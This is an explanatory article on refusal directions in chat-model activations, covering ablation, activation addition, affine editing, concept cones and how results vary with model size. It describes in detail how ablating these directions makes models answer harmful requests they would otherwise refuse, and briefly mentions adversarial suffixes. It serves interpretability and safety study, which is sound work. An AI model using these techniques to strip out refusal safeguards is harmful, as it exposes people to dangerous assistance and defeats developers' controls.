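# Is refusal in language models governed by a single direction at every model size?

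## What does it mean to say that refusal runs through a single direction?

A chat model refuses when it declines a request, usually with a short apology and sometimes with a reason. Developers train models to do this so that a system able to explain chemistry or write software will turn down a user who wants a poison or a computer virus. A 2024 study of thirteen open chat models, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), reported that one direction in the models' internal activations is enough to switch refusal off or on. Researchers have since disagreed about whether this holds at every size, partly because they test different claims under the same name.

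### Layers, activations and refusal training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes text one token at a time. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result, so that, normalisation steps aside, one layer does this:

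y = x + Attention(x)

next x = y + MLP(y)

The running vector is called the residual stream, and this account of transformers goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An activation is the vector the stream holds for one token at one layer. In current models it has thousands of entries, so it is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A direction is a way of moving through that space.

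Layers add to the stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays there for later layers to read unless something cancels it. *Talking Heads* studied two language models and found that layers write features into low-rank subspaces, which span only a handful of the thousands of available directions, and that later layers read the features from those subspaces. Refusal along one direction would be the smallest possible case, a subspace with a single dimension.

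Refusal training does not require a model to refuse through a single direction. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts paired with target answers and adjust its parameters to make those answers more probable. To teach refusal, they include harmful prompts paired with polite refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusal pairs making up about 5% of the data were often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The training objective scores only the wording of the answer, not how the model produces it, so the single direction is an empirical finding that may not hold for another model or training recipe.

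Models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes refuse harmless ones too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes several prominent 2023 releases that refused innocuous questions because of single words such as "kill"; complaints centred on Llama 2's chat models. Such refusals complicate the usual way of finding a refusal direction.

### The three formulas

That usual way is difference-in-means. Researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, record the activation at one layer and one token position, average each set, and subtract. With a for the harmful mean and b for the harmless mean, the refusal direction is

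r = a − b

The sets can be small. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used 32 prompts of each kind, while *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses 256 pairs. The two kinds of prompts differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model refuses them, so r mixes the model's recognition of harm with its decision to refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* points to evidence that these two steps happen in different layers.

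Activation addition pushes an activation x along r, with a number α setting the strength:

x′ = x + αr

Directional ablation removes whatever part of x lies along r. It uses the unit vector r̂, which is r divided by its own length, and the dot product r̂ · x, which measures how much of x points that way:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, ablate the direction at every layer and token position but add or subtract it at a single layer, which they describe as common practice. Ablation is repeated because a later layer can write the removed component back into the residual stream, whereas an added vector stays there by default.

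Suppose activations had only two entries, with a harmful mean of (4, 4) and a harmless mean of (1, 0). The difference between them is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean has a component of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6 along r̂. Ablation subtracts 5.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.36, 4.48) from the harmful mean, leaving (0.64, −0.48). Adding r to the harmless mean gives the harmful mean, (4, 4).

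Individual prompts scatter around these means. One harmful prompt might sit at (5, 2), which is 4.6 units along r̂ and 2.8 units at right angles to it. Ablation removes the 4.6 units and leaves the 2.8, which moves the prompt to (2.24, −1.68). In a real model, the space at right angles to r has thousands of dimensions. These hold the topic, the language, the grammar and everything else the model has computed about the request, so the model can still write sensible text after the ablation.

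Addition is cruder because it shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of its starting value. Adding r to the harmful mean gives (7, 8), whose component along r̂ is 10.6, nearly twice the normal value for harmful prompts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) describes this as a limitation, because with the same α the model may answer one prompt and refuse another.

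### Why zero is not the harmless average

Ablating the harmless mean (1, 0) in the same example also gives (0.64, −0.48). Both means are now the same point, so on average the direction no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ablation also moves the harmless mean away from its original position, because it removes that mean's component of 0.6 along r̂.

Marshall and colleagues object that ablation treats zero as the natural "absent" value of a behaviour, when typical activations often lie far from zero. Their correction removes the component and then puts back the amount found in the harmless mean b:

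x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ + (r̂ · b) r̂

This turns (4, 4) into (1, 0) instead of (0.64, −0.48). Adding αr gives their full method, affine concept editing, in which α = 0 sets the component to its harmless average and α = 1 sets it to its harmful average.

The correction can matter more in a real model than it appears to in two dimensions. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, plain ablation produced nonsense, while the corrected version produced coherent text. Marshall and colleagues judged from the activations that plain ablation was too strong an intervention in this model, though it had not been in Llama 2. This result comes from one unusual architecture, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises. But it does mean that an ablation can fail either because refusal needs more than one direction or because zero was the wrong point to move the activations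 to.

Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty when they delete whole components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model and lists alternatives, including mean ablation, which replaces the original value with an average, and resample ablation, which replaces it with the value from a contrasting input.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether the component along r is necessary for a refusal, and addition tests whether it is sufficient to produce one. If a model refuses a harmful prompt but stops refusing once the component is removed, the component was necessary for that refusal. It was sufficient if adding r makes the model refuse a harmless prompt it would otherwise answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) draw this distinction in *How to use and interpret activation patching* for a related technique, which copies activations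 from one model run into another, and warn that neither result implies the other.

Supplying a component and removing it can give different results. If either of two components can trigger a behaviour (an OR gate), supplying one produces the behaviour, but removing one changes nothing. If the behaviour needs both (an AND gate), removing one stops it, but supplying only one has no effect. Trained models contain structures like the OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads that take over when an experimenter disables the main ones. In one study, the backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

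Redundancy can mislead even without any takeover. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves for an idealised model that copying a component between runs measures the difference between its values on the two inputs, while deleting it measures its absolute level on one, and that neither quantity bounds the other. In a made-up example, two components each add 1.5 to a refusal score on a harmful prompt and −1 on a harmless one, and the model refuses whenever the total is above zero. The harmful prompt scores 3 and the harmless one −2. Copying one component's harmful value into the harmless run raises the total to 0.5, so the model refuses. Deleting one component from the harmful run leaves 1.5, so the model still refuses. Either component is therefore sufficient for refusal, but neither is necessary. Khemais tested the theory on small transformers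 trained on artificial tasks, so it explains how the two kinds of test can disagree, but not how often they do for refusal.

Even when adding a direction successfully induces refusal, we also learn little about what happens earlier in the model. In a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head and one later neuron. Restoring only the neuron's output recovers the answer, even though the head is also necessary, because that output already includes the head's contribution. A refusal direction might likewise be the last step of a mechanism that involves many components earlier in the model. Joad and colleagues therefore use both interventions to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, but do not claim that these tests establish causal mediation.

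Any intervention at every layer disturbs a model somewhat, so the experiments need controls. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) compares ablating the refusal direction with ablating random directions at the same places. It measures the model's lean toward refusal at the first token of the answer by taking the combined score of openings such as "Sorry" and "I'm" and subtracting that of openings such as "Sure" and "Here". This is a fair proxy for Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts audio, because all 300 recorded refusals began with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". Random directions moved the measure by no more than 0.02 anywhere. The paper also uses a stricter control, ablating a direction fitted between two sets of benign prompts, which is built the same way as r but without the contrast in harm.

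### Three claims in one sentence

"Refusal runs through a single direction" can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, that only one direction can control it, or that all refusals share one direction. Each claim requires different evidence.

The claim that one direction is enough is an existence claim, so finding one good direction in a model proves it for that model. A good direction should do more than stop refusals, since a model that produces only gibberish also stops refusing. Wollschläger and colleagues set two conditions. Adding more of the direction must steadily raise the probability of refusal, and ablating it must make the model answer harmful prompts it used to refuse while leaving its behaviour on harmless prompts intact. Even then, the proof covers only the kinds of prompt tested, a limit that Heimersheim and Nanda stress for all such work.

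The claim that only one direction can control refusal is much stronger than the claim that one direction is enough. Taken literally, it is almost certainly false, because directions close to a working one will usually work too. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ablating a direction whose cosine similarity with r is 0.95 shrinks the average gap between harmful and harmless activations to less than a third of its length, which may well be enough to prevent refusal. The stronger claim is therefore informative only if it is limited to directions far from r. Wollschläger and colleagues found counterexamples among these, including concept cones, which are sets of directions that each control refusal on their own. Their result does not contradict the weaker claim.

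One version of the claim is that all kinds of refusal share a single direction. A model may refuse because a request is dangerous, because it lacks some ability, or because the question is incomplete, but difference-in-means on harmful prompts covers only the first kind. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven sets of refusals. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of the eleven raised refusals in much the same way. Ablating the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. So adding one direction can be enough to produce refusal in general, even though only some refusals depend on it.

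### Two ways a mechanism can be messy

If a model still refuses many requests after one vector is ablated, the cause may lie within a layer or between layers. Within a layer, refusal may depend on several directions at once, in which case suppressing it requires removing the whole refusal subspace, the space those directions span. Directions can be orthogonal without being separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues show that intervening on one direction can affect another orthogonal to it, because later layers combine their inputs.

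In layer-diffuse refusal, each layer may use just one direction, but a different one from its neighbours. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the gap between the means is (3, 4) at one layer and (5, 0) at a later one. The cosine between these is 0.6. Ablating the earlier direction at the later layer changes the gap there from (5, 0) to (3.2, −2.4), which is still four-fifths as long, so a model could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones at that layer. Experiments are needed to determine whether it would. If the later layer computes its direction from the earlier one, ablating the earlier direction may also weaken the later one, and a single vector could still be enough to suppress refusal.

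Someone who pools one vector from each layer will get a space of several dimensions even if no layer uses more than one, and may then mistakenly report that refusal is multi-dimensional. Comparing directions within a single layer avoids this mistake, as does ablating each layer with its own vector. Activations also grow from layer to layer, so r can get longer without changing direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* therefore divides r at each layer by the average length of the activations there before comparing its size across layers and models. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it needs no such correction.

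## What did the first study find across thirteen models from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took one vector from one layer of each of thirteen open chat models and ablated it at every layer of that model. All thirteen then answered harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, which should not have happened if each layer used an unrelated direction for refusal. Adding the same vector at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless requests.

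The group first tried to trace refusal through individual attention heads and neurons, according to their April 2024 forum preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They found the rough outlines of a circuit but learned little from it, so they turned to directions. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, later commented that looking for a direction had been a fallback idea. He hadn't thought the result was a big deal because he already believed that most concepts correspond to single directions.

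Earlier attempts to control refusal this way had been less successful. In a 2023 experiment mentioned in the preview, adding a "harmfulness" direction to Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, raised refusals of harmless prompts by only 8 percentage points. Another group extracted a refusal direction from multiple-choice answers. This direction changed the model's multiple-choice answers but did not stop the model from refusing when it wrote freely.

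### Thirteen models and two scores

The models came from five families: Alibaba's Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), 01.AI's Yi (6 and 34), Google's Gemma (2 and 7), and Meta's Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70) and Llama-3 (8 and 70). Arditi and colleagues list Qwen and Yi as aligned by fine-tuning on example answers, and the other three families by preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers that raters prefer. A difference between a small Gemma and a large Qwen could therefore come from training rather than size. It is safer to compare sizes within a family, though the study includes more than two sizes only for Qwen and Llama-2.

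For each model, the researchers computed difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then chose one vector using another 32 prompts of each kind. They tested ablation of this vector on 100 new harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories including fraud, malware and privacy. They tested addition on 100 new harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

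Each answer received two scores. The refusal score is 1 if the answer contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and 0 otherwise. The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, labels the answer safe. Nonsense from a broken model would also get a low refusal score, but the classifier would probably label it safe. Ablation lowered both scores, which is hard to explain if it only broke the models.

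For addition, the researchers relied on the refusal score, which doesn't separate sensible refusals from strings of stock phrases. But the examples in the preview read like real refusals. For instance, when asked for five books on machine learning, Gemma 7B steered this way replied that providing them would be unethical and potentially harmful.

### Choosing one vector from hundreds

Each combination of layer and token position gives a different difference-in-means vector. Arditi and colleagues used the positions of the chat template's formatting tokens between the user's request and the answer, where the model has read the whole request and is about to reply. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which reran the method on newer models, used the last five of these positions. Five positions give 120 candidate vectors in a 24-layer model and 400 in an 80-layer model.

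Generating and judging full answers for every candidate would take a long time, so the search looks only at the first token of the answer. It adds up the probability of the tokens with which that model usually opens a refusal, such as "I" or "As". If p is the total, the model's lean towards refusal is the log-odds

log(p / (1 − p))

This is 0 when a refusal opening is as likely as not, and positive when it is more likely than that.

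The search selects the candidate whose ablation gives the lowest average log-odds on the harmful validation prompts, subject to three limits. One is that adding the candidate must raise the average log-odds on harmless prompts above 0, so that the same vector can induce refusal. The preview did not have this requirement because the group then chose vectors only by how well ablating them stopped refusals.

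The second limit restricts side effects. Ablating the candidate must leave the model's first-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged, with an average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence below 0.1. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is 0 when they are identical. If a model had only two possible openings and ablation changed their probabilities from 80% and 20% to 65% and 35%, the divergence would be roughly 0.06, so a candidate can change a model's behaviour noticeably and still pass.

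Finally, the candidate must come from the first 80% of the layers. The last layers prepare the model's output, so a vector found there might represent little more than the word "I". Ablating it would stop the model from opening with "I" and score very well, even if the model still refused in other words.

The researchers tested the selected vector on new prompts, so they could rule out that it had done well on the 32 validation prompts only by luck. This shows that one direction can control refusal in the model, but not that it is the only one, because the search returns one vector even if several would work. A failed search would not prove that no such direction exists, because the candidates are all differences of means and a working direction might not be among them. Larger models have more layers and therefore more candidates, which gives the search more chances to succeed, though neighbouring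 layers often have similar vectors.

Siu and colleagues object to judging refusal by its first token, because "I" can also open a helpful answer ("I can do that!") and a refusal can begin "Here's why I cannot help". Their method uses activations instead of wording. It looks for the vector that, when added, makes the average activations on harmless prompts most similar to those on harmful prompts and, when ablated, does the reverse. On eight newer models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, it generally performed about as well as the original search. So for models that refuse in the usual phrases, judging by the first token seems to have done little harm.

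Other researchers have used the original search unchanged. For example, *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses it with the same three limits.

### Does depth follow size?

If larger models represented refusal in a systematically different place, the chosen layer should move steadily as models grow. In three of the families, Arditi and colleagues' search chose these layers:

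| Model | Chosen layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 63% |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 58% |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 78% |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 26% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 31% |

The layer's relative depth doesn't follow model size. Within Llama-2, it rises from 44% to 65% and then falls to 26% as the models get larger. It varies more among the three models with 70 billion parameters or more than among the smaller ones, ranging from 26% in the largest Llama-2 model to 78% in the largest Qwen model, the lowest and highest values in the table.

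These layers are only a rough guide to where a model represents refusal. The search selects the vector with the lowest score, however narrow the margin, so a different set of validation prompts might have led to a distant layer. In Qwen 72B, the selected layer is very close to the depth limit, which excludes layer 64 and everything after it, and a vector from one of the excluded layers might have scored better.

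Ablating a vector from layer 62 throughout Qwen 72B, including in the early layers, nevertheless reduced refusals. This is evidence against refusal being spread widely across the model's layers, but it doesn't rule that out, because later layers may compute their directions from those in earlier layers.

### A weak result for addition in Llama-3 70B

The vector chosen for Llama-3 70B only just passed the test for sufficiency, which requires that adding the vector induce refusal, while the Llama-3 8B vector easily passed the tests for both necessity and sufficiency. On harmless validation prompts, adding the 70B vector gave an average log-odds of refusal of 0.126, compared with 7.681 for the 8B vector. A prompt with log-odds of 0.126 has about a 53% chance of receiving a refusal opening, while at 7.681 the chance is above 99.9%.

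This result may reflect the search more than the model. The search ranks candidates by ablation and uses addition only as a pass-or-fail condition, so it could have missed a vector that was much better at inducing refusal and slightly worse at preventing it. The researchers also added each vector once, at its natural length, without adjusting the strength α. That addition may be too small for the larger model.

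Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. When they used plain ablation with vectors chosen by their own method, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B answered roughly 85% to 88% of harmful prompts. Inducing refusal was harder. Plain addition made Llama 3.1 8B refuse essentially all harmless prompts, but the 70B model refused only about 70% of them. In Qwen2.5, the refusal rate fell from about 79% at 7B to 69% at 72B.

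The gap was wider with affine concept editing. Induced refusal fell from 98% in the smaller Llama 3.1 model to 30% in the larger one, and from 95% to 63% in the two Qwen2.5 models. Siu and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent refusal differently. That is possible, but they compare only two sizes in each family and use a single strength for this test. They would need to vary the strength in each model to know whether the larger ones need more directions or just greater strength.

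The original method's search did not find a direction in Gemma 2 27B. This model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts were unusually similar, which may make the difference between their means difficult to use. Siu and colleagues report a 53% answer rate after affine editing, but elsewhere in the paper they write that they could not ablate refusal in the model with that method. Size alone doesn't explain the failure, since ablation worked in two models more than twice as large.

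### Answer rates with and without a system prompt

Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent and tested three sizes each of Qwen and Llama-2 on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They ran the tests with and without the default system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation.

In Qwen, the answer rate stayed between about 75% and 84% at 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. With only 159 requests, a nine-percentage-point spread is not good evidence of a trend, so there is no sign here that a tenfold increase in size made one direction less effective. The comparison leaves out Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in the study.

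Llama-2 behaved very differently depending on the system prompt:

| Model | Answer rate with system prompt | Answer rate without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |

The 7B model was clearly easier to override than the two larger models, with or without the system prompt, but these results don't show that refusal keeps getting harder to remove as Llama-2 grows. With the system prompt, the 7B, 13B and 70B models answered 36, 11 and 7 of the 159 requests. The difference of four requests between 13B and 70B is small enough to be chance, and without the system prompt, the 70B model answered three more requests than the 13B model.

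The system prompt made a much larger difference than size did. Llama-2's default prompt contains long instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, whereas Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The model can still follow instructions after ablation, so Llama-2 may still refuse because it is following its prompt. If so, it has a second way to refuse that doesn't depend on the ablated direction.

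Larger models generally follow instructions better, which might explain why the two larger Llama-2 models refused more often with the system prompt, but not why they also refused more often without it. Qwen's figures can't settle the question because its system prompt contains no comparable instruction to refuse. A single answer rate for "Llama-2 after ablation" means little unless the researchers also report which system prompt they used.

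### Effects on other abilities

To check that ablation hadn't simply damaged the models, Arditi and colleagues ran the altered versions on four general benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). On the first three, the altered models performed much like the originals, with almost all scores within the originals' 99% confidence intervals. The exceptions were in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. Neither is the smallest or largest model in the study, so they don't suggest that side effects grow or shrink with size.

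TruthfulQA scores fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues note that the benchmark includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. The fall might therefore be part of the intended effect, since answering such a question accurately often involves rejecting its premise. It could also mean that the vector contains something besides refusal, such as general caution about doubtful claims. We can't tell from the benchmark scores which explanation is right.

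### What the direction represents

Arditi and colleagues call the vector a "refusal direction" for its effect on refusal, but write that it might represent harm or danger, or have no simple interpretation. Difference-in-means can't determine what it represents because the method doesn't separate harm from refusal.

An experiment with base models, which have not yet had chat or safety training, makes the harm interpretation more plausible. The researchers compared the directions they had found in the chat models with the activations of the corresponding base models. Activations on harmful prompts already aligned with these directions more closely than activations on harmless prompts did. Safety training may therefore connect refusal to a distinction the model learned earlier, rather than create a new direction. The comparison does not show that this distinction makes the base models refuse.

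The study contains much less evidence about how the rest of the mechanism works. The researchers examined individual components most closely when studying adversarial suffixes, strings of text that make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. In Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in the study, they found that one suffix weakened the refusal direction by drawing the attention of important heads away from the request. They did this analysis only with that suffix and that model. The results across thirteen models therefore support a shared way of controlling refusal, but they don't show whether small and large models compute the direction in the same way.

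The researchers call their work an existence proof and think their method of extracting the direction is probably not the best available. They caution that the finding may not extend to untested models, especially larger ones and the proprietary systems of the time. They had noted in the preview that future open models would be larger and might be trained differently. Later studies found that one direction was not enough in some Qwen3 models and some small Llama models.

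## If several directions control refusal, is the single-direction claim false?

The claim that one direction is enough can still be true when several directions control refusal. Researchers can test it by removing each direction on its own. If the model stops refusing whichever one they remove, the directions are alternatives and one is enough. If the model keeps refusing until they have removed all of them, the directions work jointly and one is not enough.

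Suppose a harmful request has a component of 3 along each of two orthogonal directions in a model. If the model refuses whenever the two components add up to more than 4, ablating either direction leaves a total of 3, so the model answers. If it instead refuses whenever either component is above 1, ablating one direction leaves the other at 3, so the model still refuses.

Even under that rule, ablating one direction might be enough to stop refusal. The point (3, 3) lies entirely along the diagonal between the two directions, so ablating the diagonal removes both components at once. Every single direction fails only if the harmful requests differ from one another. Suppose requests about weapons are at (4, 0) and requests about fraud are at (0, 4). Ablating the diagonal moves them to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), each of which still has a component above 1, and no other single direction stops both refusals.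 So even if two directions each fail when tested, researchers have to look for a better one before concluding that one direction is not enough.

### Searching by gradient descent

Difference-in-means is a poor way to look for a better direction, because it offers only one candidate for each layer and token position and takes no account of what that candidate does to the model's behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues start instead from the behaviour they want. They take a random vector, keep the model's parameters fixed, and adjust the vector by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes it in whatever way most reduces a loss. The loss has three parts:

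L = L(ablation) + 0.2 L(addition) + L(retain)

The ablation part is low when the model gives a high probability to answering a harmful prompt with the vector ablated. The retain part is the KL divergence between the model's outputs on harmless prompts with and without the ablation, so it penalises side effects. These two parts together express what the paper calls surgical ablation. The addition part is low when adding the vector makes the model refuse a harmless prompt. It is a proxy for monotonic scaling, the requirement that refusal become steadily more likely as the added vector grows. Training uses only one strength, so the researchers checked this requirement afterwards by varying the strength in Gemma 2 2B.

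A test on Llama 3 8B shows why the loss needs both interventions. When the loss balanced addition and ablation, ablating the resulting vector gave answer rates above 80%. When the loss included only addition, ablation gave about 20%, because gradient descent had found a direction that was good at causing refusal but that the model's refusals hardly depended on.

On seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the optimised directions stopped refusals about as well as difference-in-means did, with answer rates never more than about two percentage points apart. However, the loss on TruthfulQA was 40% smaller on average with the optimised directions. On Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the score by 7.5 points, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it by 2.9. The first study left open whether the fall in TruthfulQA scores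 is simply part of removing refusal. At least some of it seems to come from other things mixed into the difference-in-means vector.

### Concept cones

To find out whether many directions work, Wollschläger and colleagues extended the search from one vector to a whole region. They look for N basis vectors b₁ to bₙ, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. The concept cone contains every combination

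r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. Every direction in the cone has to meet both requirements by itself.

The made-up model that refuses when its total is above 4 has a two-dimensional cone. Ablating b₁ from (3, 3) leaves a total of 3, ablating the diagonal leaves 0, and ablating any direction between b₁ and b₂ leaves something from 0 to 3. These totals are all below 4, so the model answers in every case. Ablating b₁ − b₂ does nothing, because (3, 3) has no component in that direction. The directions that work fill the quarter of the plane between the basis vectors, which is why the definition rules out negative amounts of either vector.

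During training, the search samples random directions from inside the cone and also tests the basis vectors, which form the cone's edges, because the edges tend to fail first. The researchers then sampled 256 directions from each finished cone and ablated them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but their appendix lists Gemma 2 2B as an exception. That model's worst directions became much less effective at five dimensions, and the researchers suggest that it supports only four.

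This refutes the claim that only one direction can control refusal. The claim fails even if we count only directions that are far apart, because the basis vectors are orthogonal. The result does support the claim that one direction is enough, because the researchers ablated each sampled direction alone. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only one of the original search's difference-in-means candidates could induce refusal with low side effects, so a researcher relying on that search might have concluded that the model had only one usable direction.

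The models' weights show similar redundancy. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares two methods of choosing the 1% of a network most relevant to refusal. In four models, the two selections shared only 3% to 6% of their combined members, yet each was enough to install refusal.

But the directions in a cone may not be equally general. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across 18 languages, fitted five-dimensional cones in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B and measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lay along each basis direction. Along the first direction in Qwen, the gap was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in other languages. Along the remaining four, the gap outside English was near zero or negative in all three models. The study fitted the cones to stored activations and did not intervene to test them, so it measured how well the directions separate prompts,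 not whether they control refusal. Still, a direction that works on English test prompts may have little to do with how the model handles harmful requests in general.

### Do larger models support larger cones?

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that larger Qwen 2.5 models "appear to support" higher-dimensional cones of refusal directions. They compared models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found that adding dimensions made the sampled directions less effective at every size, but that the decline was faster in the smaller models. On their project page at the Technical University of Munich, they state less cautiously that larger models exhibit higher cone dimension.

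The comparison has no fixed cut-off for how well the worst directions must do before a cone counts, so it doesn't give each model a single number. The smaller models also started from a lower level. These are the answer rates on JailbreakBench before the researchers added any further dimensions:

| Model | No ablation | Difference-in-means direction ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
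| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.4% | 53.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.4% | 68.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1% | 69.2% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.9% | 76.2% | 75.7% |

One direction therefore had a larger effect in the largest Qwen 2.5 model than in the smallest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if large models needed several. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because the StrongREJECT judge was designed to mark down empty answers, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model probably gives more of those even when it doesn't refuse.

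The size trend is also much weaker for addition. When the researchers added directions from the cones to induce refusal, nearly all the cones, including the high-dimensional ones, stayed effective in all four models. If larger models had more refusal directions, we would expect a similar size trend in both tests.

Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room for refusal directions, since the residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5B model and 5,120 in the 14B model. Even 1,536 dimensions are more than enough for five orthogonal directions, so a wider stream more plausibly helps by letting a search find five that interfere less with the model's other computations.

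Cone size could also depend on how much a model's refusal signal must fall before it stops refusing. Suppose the signal is a total to which N orthogonal directions contribute equally, so ablating one of them removes 1/N of it. If a model stops refusing once it loses a quarter of the total, it has a four-dimensional cone but not a five-dimensional one. Another model that stops after losing a fifth has a five-dimensional cone, although the two models differ only in their threshold. We therefore can't tell from cone size alone whether a larger model has more refusal mechanisms or just stops refusing after a smaller loss.

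The same method gives less regular results for a different behaviour. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, used it to make models give the wrong yes-or-no answer to simple factual statements. Qwen 2.5 7B switched its answer every time at all five cone sizes. In Gemma 2, the success rate with five dimensions was 97% for the 9B model and 27% for the 2B model. But Qwen 2.5 14B did no better than the 7B model, and the 3B model went from 99% with one dimension to 45% with two and back up to 79% with four. If every direction in a four-dimensional cone works, the two-dimensional cones inside it work too, so the rise from 45% to 79% suggests that the search sometimes misses good cones. A small cone in a small model might therefore partly reflect a failed search.

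Even if the trend in Qwen 2.5 is real, it does not mean that larger models need more directions, because a larger cone gives a researcher more single directions to choose from. To test whether one direction is still enough, researchers have to remove several together and compare the result with removing the best one, as a later size comparison on Qwen3 models does.

### Orthogonal directions can still affect each other

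Because a cone's basis vectors are orthogonal, they can look like separate mechanisms. Within one layer, ablating a direction v leaves an orthogonal direction r alone:

r · (x − (v · x) v) = r · x

However, the next layer computes its output from the altered activation, so ablating v alone can also weaken the component along r. Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along r and 3 along v, and the next layer adds half of the v component to the r component. Normally the r component becomes 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. With v ablated, the layer adds nothing, and the r component stays at 2.

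Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether orthogonal refusal directions affect each other. They trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, then ran 128 harmful prompts through Gemma 2 2B and measured how strongly each direction appeared in the activations at each layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. They found similar interactions in other models. An orthogonal direction might therefore stop refusals by weakening the original one, in which case both would be part of a single mechanism.

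A cone does not rule this out either. The made-up model with the total of 4 has a two-dimensional cone, even though its output depends only on the total. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a more general version of the argument. If some direction v₀ has no effect on later layers, then adding v + v₀ changes the output in the same way as adding v, at least for small changes. There are infinitely many such vectors, and none of them is evidence of a new mechanism.

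Their experiments cover five traits, such as politeness and sentiment, but not refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had nearly the same effect on the model's writing. That may mean many vectors are interchangeable, but two vectors can also have similar effects because both effects are small. The argument applies only partly to ablation. If v₀ is orthogonal to v and equally long, and the activation has no component along v₀, ablating v + v₀ removes only half of the component along v. Adding v to the activation can therefore give the same result as adding v + v₀, even when ablating them gives different results. This may be one reason Wollschläger and colleagues found it easier to build large cones for inducing refusal than for stopping it.

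To look for separate mechanisms, they defined a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one does not change the other's cosine similarity with the activations at any layer under study. The condition covers indirect effects through later layers as well as the geometry within one layer. In practice, the search penalises changes only over the first 90% of layers, because including the last ones restricted the model's output too much.

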